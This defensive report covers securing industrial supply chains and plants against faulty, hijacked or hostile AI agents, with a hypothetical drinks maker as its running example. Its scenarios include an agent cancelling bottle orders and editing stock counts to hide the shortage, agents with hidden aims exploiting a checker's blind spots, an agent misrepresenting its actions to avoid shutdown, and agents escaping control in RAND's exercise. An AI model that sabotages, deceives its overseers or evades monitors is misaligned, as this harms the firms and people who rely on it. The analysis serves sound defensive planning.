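AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, or is itself a regulated product. In either case, the product must require an independent assessment. A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property, but purely financial loss does not count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the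 final amendments, gives the example of an AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Efficiency isn't a safety purpose, but the AI is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or fill the house with carbon monoxide.

The amendments move most of the requirements for AI in machinery into the EU's machinery law, where the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an article from the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, says this should in principle mean that manufacturers don't need two separate assessments.

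Applied to the drinks maker, the rules give roughly this result:

| Use of AI | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Sales forecasts, bottle orders, production schedules | No |
| Route planning | No, unless it assigns work according to drivers' behaviour or personal traits |
| Pallet robots | Possibly, if the AI keeps them from hitting people; the machinery law would set most of the duties |
| Setpoints for the juice heater | Possibly, if a failure could injure someone and the equipment needs an independent assessment |
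| Driverless trucks | Possibly, but vehicle law would set most of the duties |

The cold store is harder to classify. If its AI lets the juice warm up, nobody gets hurt, but the draft's definition of harm includes damage to property, and spoiled juice is arguably damaged property. A lawyer for the drinks maker would call it a financial loss. The classification would also depend on how the refrigeration equipment reaches the market.

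The exception for route planning comes from a different part of the Act, which covers employment. That part also classes software that rates warehouse workers by their speed as high-risk. So the drinks maker could have more duties for the program that ranks its forklift drivers than for the agent that can cancel all its bottle orders. This is consistent with the Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, which a bottle shortage doesn't threaten. But it means the strictest duties mostly won't apply to the AI systems best placed to stop production.

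### An AI that is an authorised user

Suppose the drinks maker follows every rule that applies to it, but its ordering agent starts cancelling bottle deliveries. The agent cancels two on Monday and postpones three on Tuesday, giving a plausible reason each time, and by Thursday the production line has no bottles.

Suppose an AI agent sabotages a supply chain by changing orders, which its role allows. Its login is genuine, so it passes the identity check. The vendor has answered the security questionnaire, the component list is correct, and the agent stays inside its assigned network zone. It isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Under NIS2 the firm may have to report the incident, but only once the disruption is serious. Nobody has broken a specific rule, because most of the rules cover who may give a command, not the combined effect of a series of permitted commands.

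The rules would still have limited the damage to the firm's bottle orders. Good network zones would have kept the agent away from the juice heater. Separate logins for each system would have prevented it from changing the stock count to hide the shortage, and would have let investigators trace each cancellation to the agent. Supplier vetting would have made it somewhat less likely that the agent came with a hidden backdoor.

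The broad duties could protect against sabotage by an AI system better than the detailed ones. ISO 28000, C-TPAT and NIS2 all require a firm to assess its risks. A firm that took this seriously could list its own AI agent among them, but little in the three would prompt it to do so. Joint government guidance on AI in operational technology does address the subject, though it is voluntary.

High-risk systems are better covered. The European Union says the AI Act's requirements for them address unpredictable model behaviour as well as attacks by outsiders. The Act also requires makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for those makers lists loss of control as one such risk. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic may therefore have to study whether its model could act against people. But the company can't know how many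 bottles a drinks maker has left, so it can't judge whether cancelling the next day's delivery would be harmful.

In many firms, one employee orders goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third pays, so a thief needs an accomplice. Accountants used this principle, called separation of duties, long before AI, and NIST's security controls include it. A firm weakens this safeguard if it gives all three jobs to one AI agent, or to three agents that run on the same model. Under the rule as it is usually written, those three agents would count as separate users.

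### Would the existing rules be enough?

There is a good case that most firms need to apply existing rules properly before anyone writes new ones. Most known attacks on industry succeed through exposed devices, weak passwords and poorly controlled remote access. According to Help Net Security, the SANS report found that the entry points in 2026 were largely the same as the year before, but that attacks had changed in speed, scale and stealth. Booz Allen's models mostly relied on the devices' own commands. Restricting those commands and changing default passwords would hinder both human and AI attackers.

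Existing security practice also applies to a firm's own AI agent. Under least privilege, an ordering agent wouldn't have permission to change stock figures, and it might be able to cancel only one delivery a day without approval. Under separation of duties, someone else would confirm the cancellations. These controls work against a careless, hijacked or hostile agent, so a firm can use them without a theory of AI motives.

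Applying existing supply chain security rules well would probably prevent or contain most attacks by outsiders. These attacks are also the most likely form of AI sabotage, so the same rules would plausibly prevent or contain most cases of it. The evidence is indirect because nobody has compared AI-related harm at firms that follow the rules closely with harm at similar firms that don't. Such a comparison is barely possible while so few cases are public.

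Existing practices are also fully applied much less often than they would have to be for the argument to hold. Help Net Security reports that only 18% of respondents in the SANS survey were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, and even that confidence may be too high. Customs officials let a member of their own scheme stay in it through dozens of incidents. Governments have not fully enforced C-TPAT in more than 20 years, though enforcing the existing rules might be cheaper than writing better ones.

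Existing practice offers the weakest protection against an agent whose ordinary job includes the harmful action. Least privilege removes access a job doesn't require, but a buyer must be able to cancel orders. A cap of one cancellation a day would have kept the line in the example running. But if the bottle supplier had sent out a contaminated batch, the agent would need to cancel every delivery at once, and the cap would delay it until the firm reached someone who could lift the limit. The standards leave each firm to decide how much of that delay is acceptable.

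## Limits placed between an AI and the machines

A command to a machine passes through several devices, and a firm can set a limit at each one. Suppose the drinks maker installs an AI agent that adjusts the cold store's temperature to save electricity. The agent logs in to the supervisory system and requests a new setpoint, which a person may have to approve. The request then crosses the network into the plant, passes through a program that checks the value, and reaches the controller that runs the cooling. If the result is dangerous, a separate protective device can act.

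### The joint guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives official advice on these limits. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The guidance has four principles. Owners should understand the particular risks of AI and check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. They should make named people responsible for the AI and test it away from live equipment first. They should build in human oversight and a way to fail safely, so that a process can return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI misbehaves.

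The agencies mostly have in mind an AI that gives advice. Their example is a program that reads data from a generator and predicts failures 30 days ahead. They say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models can invent plausible but false information. They also advise owners to limit an AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. By that standard, the cold store agent should recommend temperatures rather than set them.

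The guidance is voluntary. Its list of risks, which it calls non-exhaustive, includes hacked AI, inaccurate AI and staff who forget how to work without AI, but not an AI that works against its owner. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies wrote, comes closer to covering that risk by warning that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. It also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A firm that followed this literally could not let an agent cancel all its bottle deliveries, because that would stop the plant.

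### Permissions and identities

The drinks maker can start by limiting which values the agent may change. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. With these permissions, the cold store agent could read every temperature in the plant but change only the cold store's setpoint. Someone who hijacked the agent could not use it to change the juice heater or switch off an alarm.

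Engineers would have to list the data points each agent needs and revise the list whenever the equipment changed. Old equipment makes these limits harder to enforce. CISA notes that most OT networks work without authentication, so their controllers may obey any command that reaches them. The drinks maker would then need a gateway in front of the controller to enforce the permissions, and a command that arrived by another route would bypass them.

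Permissions also tend to be too broad from the start. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an imaginary organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, when the agent starts work. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The guidance recommends checking permissions at each action and forbidding agents to change their own permissions.

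A firm can also limit how long access lasts. A vendor's AI might be able to write to the refrigeration controller only during a two-hour maintenance visit. This reduces how long a stolen login is useful, but a repair at three in the morning may have to wait for someone to grant access. CISA therefore insists on emergency accounts, with short lifespans and strict auditing. An AI that obtained such an account could get around most of the other limits.

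A firm can give each agent a separate identity, with its own login for each task. If the cold store agent misbehaves, the firm can cut it off without stopping bottle orders, and investigators can see which agent sent which command. CISA's December guidance calls for an AI's identity in the logs to be distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, and the Australian-led guidance adds that agents should not be able to write to those logs. The main drawback is the work of managing more logins and keys. The safeguard fails if operators and software share one account, as they do on some old control systems, or if one agent can get another to act for it.

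### Human approval

A person who approves each command can stop one that is technically valid but makes no sense, which no permission system can do. But if the cold store agent asked for a change every ten minutes, operators would have to review 144 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, the reviews would take 72 minutes, spread over every shift.

People who review requests also approve many that they should reject. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 34 people reviewed an agent's actions as it worked. They approved 96 (40%) of the 238 requests that went beyond what the agent should have done.

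Another group wrote permission rules beforehand and reviewed only the actions that their rules referred to a person. They approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, but because their rules had already filtered the requests, the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The rules didn't block enough overreach to make up for these approvals. In the first 94 usable submissions, people who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed actions one by one. Only 16 of the 94 had written rules, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Engineers who know a cold store well might write better rules than these participants did.

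Time pressure seems to make review worse. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people short of time put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some kept approving actions but checked only whether the final result worked, so a log of human approvals is poor evidence that anyone was paying attention. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and, when in a hurry, sometimes skipping review.

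Both studies rely on self-reports, and neither measures how many more errors a reviewer misses when hurried. Plant operators may do better than programmers, since they have formal training and can see that a mistake might hurt someone. But they also have to answer alarms and run a production line, and they would probably review less carefully when tired, such as in the last hour of a night shift.

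The design of the approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents that work on users' files, and found that weak review by the user had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. For the cold store, the request should read "Warm 240,000 bottles of juice from 3 to 5.5 °C by three o'clock" rather than "write 5.5 to the setpoint", so that the operator can judge the effect.

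According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued for sending people only uncertain or higher-impact actions for approval. That would help with a careless agent, but a hostile one could describe a harmful change as minor or bury it among dozens of harmless requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the person can see what is happening independently of the agent. By that standard, the operator at the drinks maker would need a thermometer and a stock list that the agent can't alter.

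### One-way links

A data diode is a hardware gateway that lets data through in only one direction. If the drinks maker put one between the plant and an AI in the cloud, the AI could receive temperatures but could not send a setpoint back, whatever login it had. In its December guidance, CISA prefers this sort of arrangement.

The firm would give up automatic adjustment, so an operator would have to type in each recommended temperature, and the vendor could not use that link to repair anything. The protection fails if somebody opens a second connection for convenience, or if the operator enters the AI's recommendations without checking them. A diode at the plant's edge does nothing about an AI built into the control system. A past president of the International Society of Automation points out in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that the zones of IEC 62443 can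 stop such an AI from communicating with the outside. It could still send commands within its own zone.

### Checking the setpoint

If the AI is allowed to change setpoints itself, a simple program can check each value before it reaches the controller. According to Help Net Security, Michael Hoffman's 2026 report for SANS recommends that the program reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change, flag anything outside the normal operating range, and require a person to approve changes that affect safety. Control systems already check operators' entries in much the same way.

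Suppose the drinks maker allows cold store setpoints from 2 to 6 °C and limits changes to 0.5 °C an hour. If the agent requests 9 °C, the program rejects the request and leaves the setpoint unchanged. A request to go from 3 to 5.5 °C is within the limits, but the change takes five hours. If the firm treats anything above 4 °C as unusual, the program also alerts an operator, who has most of those five hours to find out why the agent requested it.

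The rate cap has to limit the total change over an hour. If it limited only the size of each request, an agent that asked for half a degree every ten minutes could warm the store by 3 °C in an hour. The cap also delays useful changes, since going back from 5.5 to 3 °C would take another five hours. The firm could allow faster cooling than warming, if the equipment is capable of it.

These checks are inexpensive and don't depend on anyone's attention, and a persuasive explanation can't change the limits. They fail if the AI can edit the limits. They also test only the requested setpoint, not the air temperature, so they can approve an acceptable setpoint while the juice is too warm. If the sensor reads 3 °C too low, a setpoint of 4 °C will keep the store at 7 °C. CISA's December guidance suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses.

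Hoffman's checks are sensible engineering, but Help Net Security's account reports no test of how much harm they prevent. Few firms seem to have tested their AI safeguards. In the Takepoint survey, just over a third of respondents had controls to protect their AI tools from manipulation, and Nozomi Networks reports that only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them.

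### Local switches and safety systems

Many machines have a switch that selects local or remote control. If a cold store's controller were switched to local, it would keep the temperature someone had set on its panel and would not respond to the AI's commands. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a motor in local control would not start remotely, although the models often found ways around the defences that slowed them down.

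Someone has to walk to the machine to use the switch, and while it is set to local, the firm loses the electricity savings and cannot adjust the store remotely. The most likely failure is that staff leave the switch on remote because that is easier. A cold store can hold one temperature for days by itself, but a more complicated process may need constant coordination. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that only 15% of the practitioners SANS surveyed said their critical processes could run safely for more than 48 hours in manual mode without central control, and 40% did not know.

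A safety system is the last limit, and it works regardless of who sent the command or why. The cold store's gas detector protects the staff but not the juice, so the drinks maker could add a separate thermostat that takes over at 7 °C and returns the store to a fixed 3 °C. The thermostat would cost some money and need regular testing, and a faulty one could override a working control system.

Both devices are useful only while they stay independent. If the new thermostat took its reading from the sensor the controller already used, a fault in that sensor would make both the thermostat and the controller fail. CISA recommends separating safety systems from control systems on the network, and its examples of malware built for industrial equipment include Trisis, which targeted safety systems.

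### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the drinks maker has two safeguards, and each fails to stop 1% of harmful commands. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of 1% of those commands, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, such as a bad sensor or a contractor who set up both devices wrongly. Those shared failures alone let through 0.1% of harmful commands. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each safeguard, coincide on about 0.008%. Together that makes about 0.11%, or roughly one command in 900. The general formula is

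P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is the chance that one safeguard fails and β is the share of its failures that it has in common with the other. With p at 1%, the result depends almost entirely on β:

| Share of failures in common | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 90% | 0.90% |

Adding more safeguards of the same kind barely helps. If a tenth of failures are common to all of them, a third would reduce the 0.11% only to about 0.10%. A third safeguard that also failed 1% of the time, but for entirely unrelated reasons, would reduce it to about 0.001%.

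### One AI checking another

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that a second agent check new tasks against the firm's policy. The Centre would let several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and would also require a person's approval when the stakes are high. A second agent is fast and isn't subject to boredom, so it is an attractive option given the evidence on human approval.

How much the checker helps depends on β, the share of its mistakes that coincide with the agent's. If the cold store agent and its checker run on the same model, they have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. If the agent sends a harmful command 1% of the time, the checker wrongly approves 1% of commands, and half of these mistakes coincide, then the checker only halves the rate of harmful commands that get through, from 1% to about 0.5%. Nobody has published β for agents in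 factories, but Anthropic's monitor gives reason to worry, since it would have accepted Mythos 5's false claim that everything was simulated.

The formula assumes that mistakes happen at random, so it understates the risk from deliberate sabotage. A malicious delivery note that fools the agent may also fool the checker if both read it. An agent with a hidden aim could wait for the cases its checker tends to miss, and a checker built on the same model might share the aim.

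The firm can lower β by using another developer's model as the checker and showing it only the command and independent readings, not the agent's explanation. Models from different developers may still make similar mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. The crude program that rejects 9 °C has less in common with either model. It applies its limit without any knowledge of juice, and nothing in a delivery note can change the result.

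### Permitted commands that do harm together

Every check described so far applies to one command at a time. Suppose the drinks maker's juice keeps for 30 days at 3 °C, each day at 6 °C uses up two of those days, and the supermarket accepts only juice with at least 15 days left. Pallets normally spend five days in the cold store. One agent raises the setpoint to 6 °C to save electricity. The agent that runs the warehouse sends out the newest pallets first because they are nearest the door, so the older ones stay for ten days. Either change alone would leave the older juice with 20 days, but together they leave it with 10, too few for the supermarket to accept.

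| Temperature | Days in the store | Days of life left | Supermarket accepts it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 5 | 25 | Yes |
| 6 °C | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| 3 °C | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| 6 °C | 10 | 10 | No |

Both agents stay within their limits, and either change alone would be harmless, but together the changes ruin the older juice. Two well-meaning agents could cause this by accident, or a hostile AI that controlled both could do it on purpose. Tighter temperature limits would help here, but the next harmful combination might involve cleaning times and truck departures, and the firm can't ban every command that could contribute to one.

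Finding such combinations requires a hazard analysis of the whole system. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed with colleagues. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent, here unsaleable juice, and the conditions that lead to them, such as juice that ages too much before it leaves. They then draw a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands, and the feedback each receives. For each command, they ask whether harm could result from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continuing it for too long or stopping it too soon. Finally, they work out how each harmful case could arise.

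In the cold store, this would show that sending the newest pallets first is unsafe when the store is warm, and that neither agent has information about what the other is doing. The remedy is a rule that each pallet of juice must leave before it spoils. A separate program could calculate each pallet's remaining life from a temperature record that neither agent can edit, and make the warehouse release the pallet in time. The rule works whether an agent is clumsy, hijacked or hostile, because it doesn't depend on why an agent gave a command.

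STPA takes days or weeks of work by people who know the plant, and the firm has to revise it when an agent gets a new task. It doesn't estimate how likely a bad combination is, so managers still have to decide which ones to spend money on. Analysts can also miss things, especially outside their own firm. The Australian-led guidance recommends system-theoretic methods for analysing the security of AI agents, but the drinks maker could draw only part of the diagram. It sees the orders that the supermarket's software sends, but can't tell which rules or AI model produced them.

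## Keeping goods moving when the AI is switched off

If a hostile or faulty agent gets past all these limits, the drinks maker has to take away the agent's authority and still deliver juice. It has to notice the harm, decide which systems to distrust, isolate them, work by hand, restore clean software and data, and check the goods it made or moved in the meantime. These steps overlap because trucks have to leave before the company has identified all the false records.

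Suppose the scheduling agent has been entering false data in the production schedule, stock figures and batch records for three weeks. Nobody at the firm knows yet whether an outsider hijacked the agent, the firm gave it a bad target, or the agent has an aim of its own.

### Noticing the harm

The first person to notice the sabotage may be a forklift driver who can't find bottles that the screen shows as in stock. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* notes that 30% of the industrial cases Dragos handled in 2025 began with a hunch that something was wrong, and that in most cases nobody had recorded the network data needed to confirm an attack.

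Detection also seems to be getting slower. Help Net Security reports that organisations in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of 696 practitioners caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from about half in each of the two previous years. They found 38% of the incidents through dedicated industrial monitoring, more than through any other method. Such monitoring would probably work less well against the scheduling agent, because the agent makes its false entries through its usual login.

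Counting stock by hand is an alternative that takes little work. Suppose the drinks maker has 20 storage areas and the agent has falsified the figures for five. If someone counts one area a day, chosen at random from all 20, the chance of finding a false figure is 25% on the first day, 76% within five days and 94% within ten. The agent must not be able to predict which area will be counted next or edit the count afterwards.

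### Deciding what to distrust

It is safer to start by distrusting everything the agent could have changed, including records that nobody has shown to be false, because a lack of evidence of tampering may only mean that nobody kept any. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) describes a break-in at a US utility in May 2025. The intruders stole login tokens and used them to move through the network. The responders couldn't confirm whether the intruders had moved towards the plant's control systems, because the neighbouring networks had recorded too little.

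At the drinks maker, a list of the agent's permissions would narrow the search:

| Record | Could the agent change it? | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Empty bottles in stock | Yes | A count in the store |
| Production schedule | Yes | The line crew's own notes |
| Juice batch records | Yes | Laboratory samples and the heater's separate temperature log |
| Cold store temperature | No | A second thermometer |
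| Deliveries to the supermarket | No | The supermarket's receipts |

Few firms could draw up such a table quickly, since many don't know what their AI can write to. There is some evidence that good equipment records speed up recovery. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026) reports on a Honeywell Technologies survey of 603 leaders in critical infrastructure. Among those who had been through a significant incident, 42% of those with a good equipment inventory were running again within six hours, compared with 25% of those with a weaker inventory or none. The second group had only 91 members, so with sampling error alone the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 27 percentage points. Firms with good inventories may also do many other things well, which could explain part of the gap.

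Distrusting too many systems is also expensive. If the drinks maker doesn't know which ones the agent could reach, it may have to stop the whole plant, much as Maersk and Jaguar Land Rover shut down systems that might have been unaffected.

### Isolating the agent and the plant

The firm should first revoke the agent's logins, which takes minutes if the agent has its own. The firm then has to look for anything the agent left behind, such as orders scheduled for the following week or accounts it created for other programs.

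If the damage may have reached the plant's controls, the firm may also have to disconnect them. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, has the most detailed public advice on this. Its *CI Fortify* (2025) sets operators of critical infrastructure the target of running their vital systems for three months without any connection to other networks. Its *CI Fortify* (2026), published jointly with CISA (2026) in collaboration with the FBI and other partners, explains how to disconnect in stages.

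The 2026 guidance describes a fictional electricity company that isolates its systems in stages. It first cuts off staff who work remotely, then remote access from inside its own offices. Next it closes all links between its control systems and its other computers, then the less important links to other control systems. Finally, it isolates the vital systems completely. Managers choose the trigger for each stage in advance. At the drinks maker, the trigger for cutting the plant's cloud connection might be a setpoint change that nobody can explain.

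The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one or two can miss a dependency, such as controllers that take their clock from an office server. It also recommends monitoring afterwards in case somebody reconnects the networks, and keeping a printed copy of the plan. The printed copy is particularly useful against an AI agent that can read or change the firm's files.

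Isolation has two large weaknesses in this scenario. Like a data diode, it doesn't stop an agent that runs inside the plant's own network. A haulage firm also can't easily isolate trucks spread over a thousand miles of road. For dispersed sites and firms that depend on internet services, where complete isolation may be unworkable, the guidance recommends stronger defences at the boundary instead.

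*New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes John Strand, the owner of a security company, who says that some old systems can't be isolated without serious operational problems. He is probably right about many factories today, which is a good reason to test the plan on a quiet Sunday, when a failure would do less harm than during an attack.

### Working by hand

A manual fallback is a prepared way to run an operation by hand or with simpler tools when its usual software is unavailable or untrusted. The drinks maker's fallback could be crude. A standing order for 240,000 bottles a day, the amount the line uses, would replace the ordering agent. The production manager could repeat the schedule from the most recent week that everyone trusts. A dispatcher with a whiteboard can assign 14 loads a day to 12 trucks, and the cold store can hold 3 °C on its local switch.

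The firm would pay more for electricity and make more late deliveries, but most of the juice would arrive. A logistics platform that books thousands of loads an hour does not have this option because it could never find enough dispatchers, so its customers would need their own fallbacks. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* says the outage at Collins Aerospace shows the need for rapid recovery or manual fallbacks where a third party runs a critical system.

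A firm working by hand also has to choose which customers to supply first. Under the Australian guidance, operators should identify critical customers beforehand and set a delivery target for each. The drinks maker might supply a hospital kitchen before a supermarket.

### Where the 15% comes from

Discussions of manual work mostly cite one figure, that only 15% of organisations could fully sustain it for more than 48 hours. The figure comes from the SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), by Jason Christopher. The survey's sponsors include the industrial security company Claroty. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition cited the figure in a report published on 17 November 2026, a week after SANS presented the survey, and The IT Nerd repeated it from that report.

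According to Help Net Security, the question was about safe production without centralised control. Besides the 15% who said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know, which leaves about 11% for all other answers. If everyone who did not know were in fact fully capable, the true share would be 55%. The 15% therefore shows how few practitioners are confident in their fallback, and the share of plants that would actually stop could be quite different.

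The question was also not about AI. A plant that loses its central control system is much worse off than one that loses only a scheduling agent, because in the second case operators still have their screens. The 15% figure becomes relevant if the agent had write access to the supervisory system and the firm can no longer trust that system.

Security chiefs were far more confident than practitioners. All who answered said their plant would keep running even if its office computers were completely compromised. Of these, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% expected to manage temporarily by hand. The security chiefs were asked a slightly different question, and SANS warns that their sample was smaller. But only 14% of them reported routine technical tests, so the practitioners, who would have to do the work, are probably the better guide.

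### Restoring software and data

A firm hit by ransomware can usually tell when its computers stopped working and restore a copy from the day before. False data is harder to remove. If the drinks maker keeps daily copies for 14 days and the agent has been falsifying figures for 21, every copy contains false figures. The drinks maker can reinstall the software from a clean original, but it has to count its stock to get correct figures.

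The Australian Signals Directorate plans for cases in which ordinary backups are missing or can no longer be trusted. It recommends that operators keep offline copies of software and settings that they have tested and know to be good, and store spare equipment where staff can reach it quickly.

Backups need testing because an intact backup can still be useless. Shankar Somasundaram runs Asimily, a company that inventories connected devices. In Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring faster* (2026), he describes plants that had a copy of a controller's settings but had lost the engineer who knew why those settings were chosen, so nobody could confirm that the restored state was correct. He has also seen firms wait two weeks for a vendor's specialist, and some recoveries run months over schedule. These are a vendor's anecdotes, but they are consistent with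 the survey data. SANS Institute (2025) found that almost one in five incidents took more than a month to fully fix, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the longest shutdown in the 2026 survey lasted a year.

Restoring the AI is a separate decision that depends on what caused the sabotage. If the agent acted on a poisoned note in its memory, the firm has to delete the note and any copies. If the model has an unwanted aim, reinstalling the same model brings the problem back. The firm may need months to find out which happened, so it would do well to resume production without the agent and later bring it back only as an adviser.

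### Sound juice that nobody can sell

False records can make safe goods unsellable. The drinks maker has 240,000 bottles of juice from five days of production in its cold store. The heater treated every bottle correctly, but the agent altered the batch records for one of those days, and nobody knows which. The supermarket can't see whether juice was heated enough, so it relies on the records. Until the firm can show which batches are safe, it has to hold all of them, including those from the four days with accurate records.

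Laboratory tests help, but the number required depends on the kind of fault. If a whole tank went unheated, testing a few bottles from it would probably reveal the fault. If a brief fault affected one bottle in a hundred, the laboratory would need to test about 300 random bottles to have a 95% chance of finding an affected one. If it affected one in a thousand, the laboratory would need to test about 3,000.

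Meanwhile, the juice is ageing, and the supermarket still only accepts it with at least 15 days of its 30-day shelf life left. The oldest batch will become unsaleable after about ten more days of investigation, and the newest after about fifteen. The firm could then lose the entire stock even if nothing is wrong with any of the bottles.

A temperature log that the AI can't edit would let staff check most of the refrigerated stock in an afternoon. Goods already on the road need the same check, because a driver can confirm that 30,000 bottles arrived but not that the truck stayed cold overnight.

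### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

A government would face the same decisions across thousands of firms at once. Smith and colleagues explored this in Robot Insurgency, an exercise of about two hours that they ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond.

In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking control of factories, for reasons nobody knew.

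Participants' responses depended heavily on whom they blamed. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war that called for pre-empting China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid Chinese help to lock down networks. That help would have been very hard to get in the second week if they had wrongly blamed China in the first and mobilised against it.

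They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The drinks maker is better off, because revoking the agent's logins and counting the bottles are right whatever the cause. The cause matters mainly when the firm decides what to restore.

In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to coordinate with the companies that made and ran them, many of which might be foreign. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, but participants in two runs worried that putting switches in so many products could threaten security and civil rights. A switch that stops every truck of one make would also be a tempting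 target for a saboteur.

The exercise can show what officials would ask for in a crisis and where their plans conflict. The same gap appeared in all four groups, so it probably didn't come from one person's opinion. But the exercise gives no evidence that such an attack is likely or even possible, because its designers wrote the attack into the scenario and deliberately emphasised loss of control. They also didn't test whether a selective shutdown would work.

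The choice of participants also matters. RAND's table lists 50 places across the four runs, 33 filled by analysts from RAND and other research organisations and the rest by current or former officials. It has no category for people who run factories, ports or truck fleets. Such people might have known of shutdown options that the officials didn't, or explained why a shutdown that sounds simple in Washington would spoil a week's food.

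### Measures to prepare in advance

After its own war game about attacks on American logistics, CSIS proposed that federal contracts and grants require phishing-resistant logins and the five measures below. The examples apply these measures to the drinks maker.

| Measure | How it would help | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage, a record of where each figure came from and who changed it | The firm could release the four good batches and hold one | The agent can edit the record |
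| Unalterable backups | No agent could corrupt the saved copies | The figures were already false when the firm saved them |
| Tested model rollback, a return to an earlier version of the AI | The firm could undo a bad update | The earlier version has the same flaw, or its provider has withdrawn it |
| Constrained permissions | The firm would have fewer records to distrust | The agent's job includes the harmful action |
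| Manual procedures | Deliveries would continue during repairs | Nobody has practised them |

The war game is weak evidence for the measures, since CSIS didn't replay it with them in place. A better argument is that each measure speeds up a particular step of the response. Data lineage probably deserves the most attention, because few firms would think of it as a way to save goods. CSIS wants the measures required for systems that support military mobilisation, so an ordinary drinks maker would have to adopt them voluntarily.

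A second bottle supplier would help too, if it doesn't depend on the same software as the first. In a crisis, the firm would also compete with its neighbours for help. The Australian Signals Directorate expects operators to need the same vendors, fuel, chemicals and incident specialists at the same time. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that US guidance also tells operators to plan for a crisis in which telecommunications, the internet and vendors may be unreliable. The drinks maker should therefore keep its suppliers' phone numbers on paper and agree with each supplier what to send if it hears nothing from the firm.

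Drills show whether these measures work. The SANS Institute recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand, and elsewhere recommends a quarterly discussion exercise led by engineers. Help Net Security reports that 29% of organisations test annually. Of those that also fully include industrial systems in their recovery plans, 46% said they could restart their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Both figures are the firms' own estimates, and practice may raise confidence more than ability.

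Many drills also leave out the people who matter most, the plant managers and front-line operators. Leaders said these staff had to attend only 58% of their exercises, compared with 83% for office IT security staff.

### What spare stock costs

Suppose the drinks maker considers holding extra finished drinks worth €5 million. Storage, insurance, spoilage and the cost of the money tied up come to 20% of that value a year, or €1 million. If the stock would prevent five days of lost sales at €3 million a day, it would save €15 million each time it was needed. It pays when

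p > hV / (nL) = (0.20 × €5 million) / (5 × €3 million) ≈ 6.7%

where p is the yearly chance of such a stoppage, h the holding cost, V the value of the stock, n the number of lost days it prevents and L the loss per day. A chance of 6.7% means one such stoppage about every 15 years.

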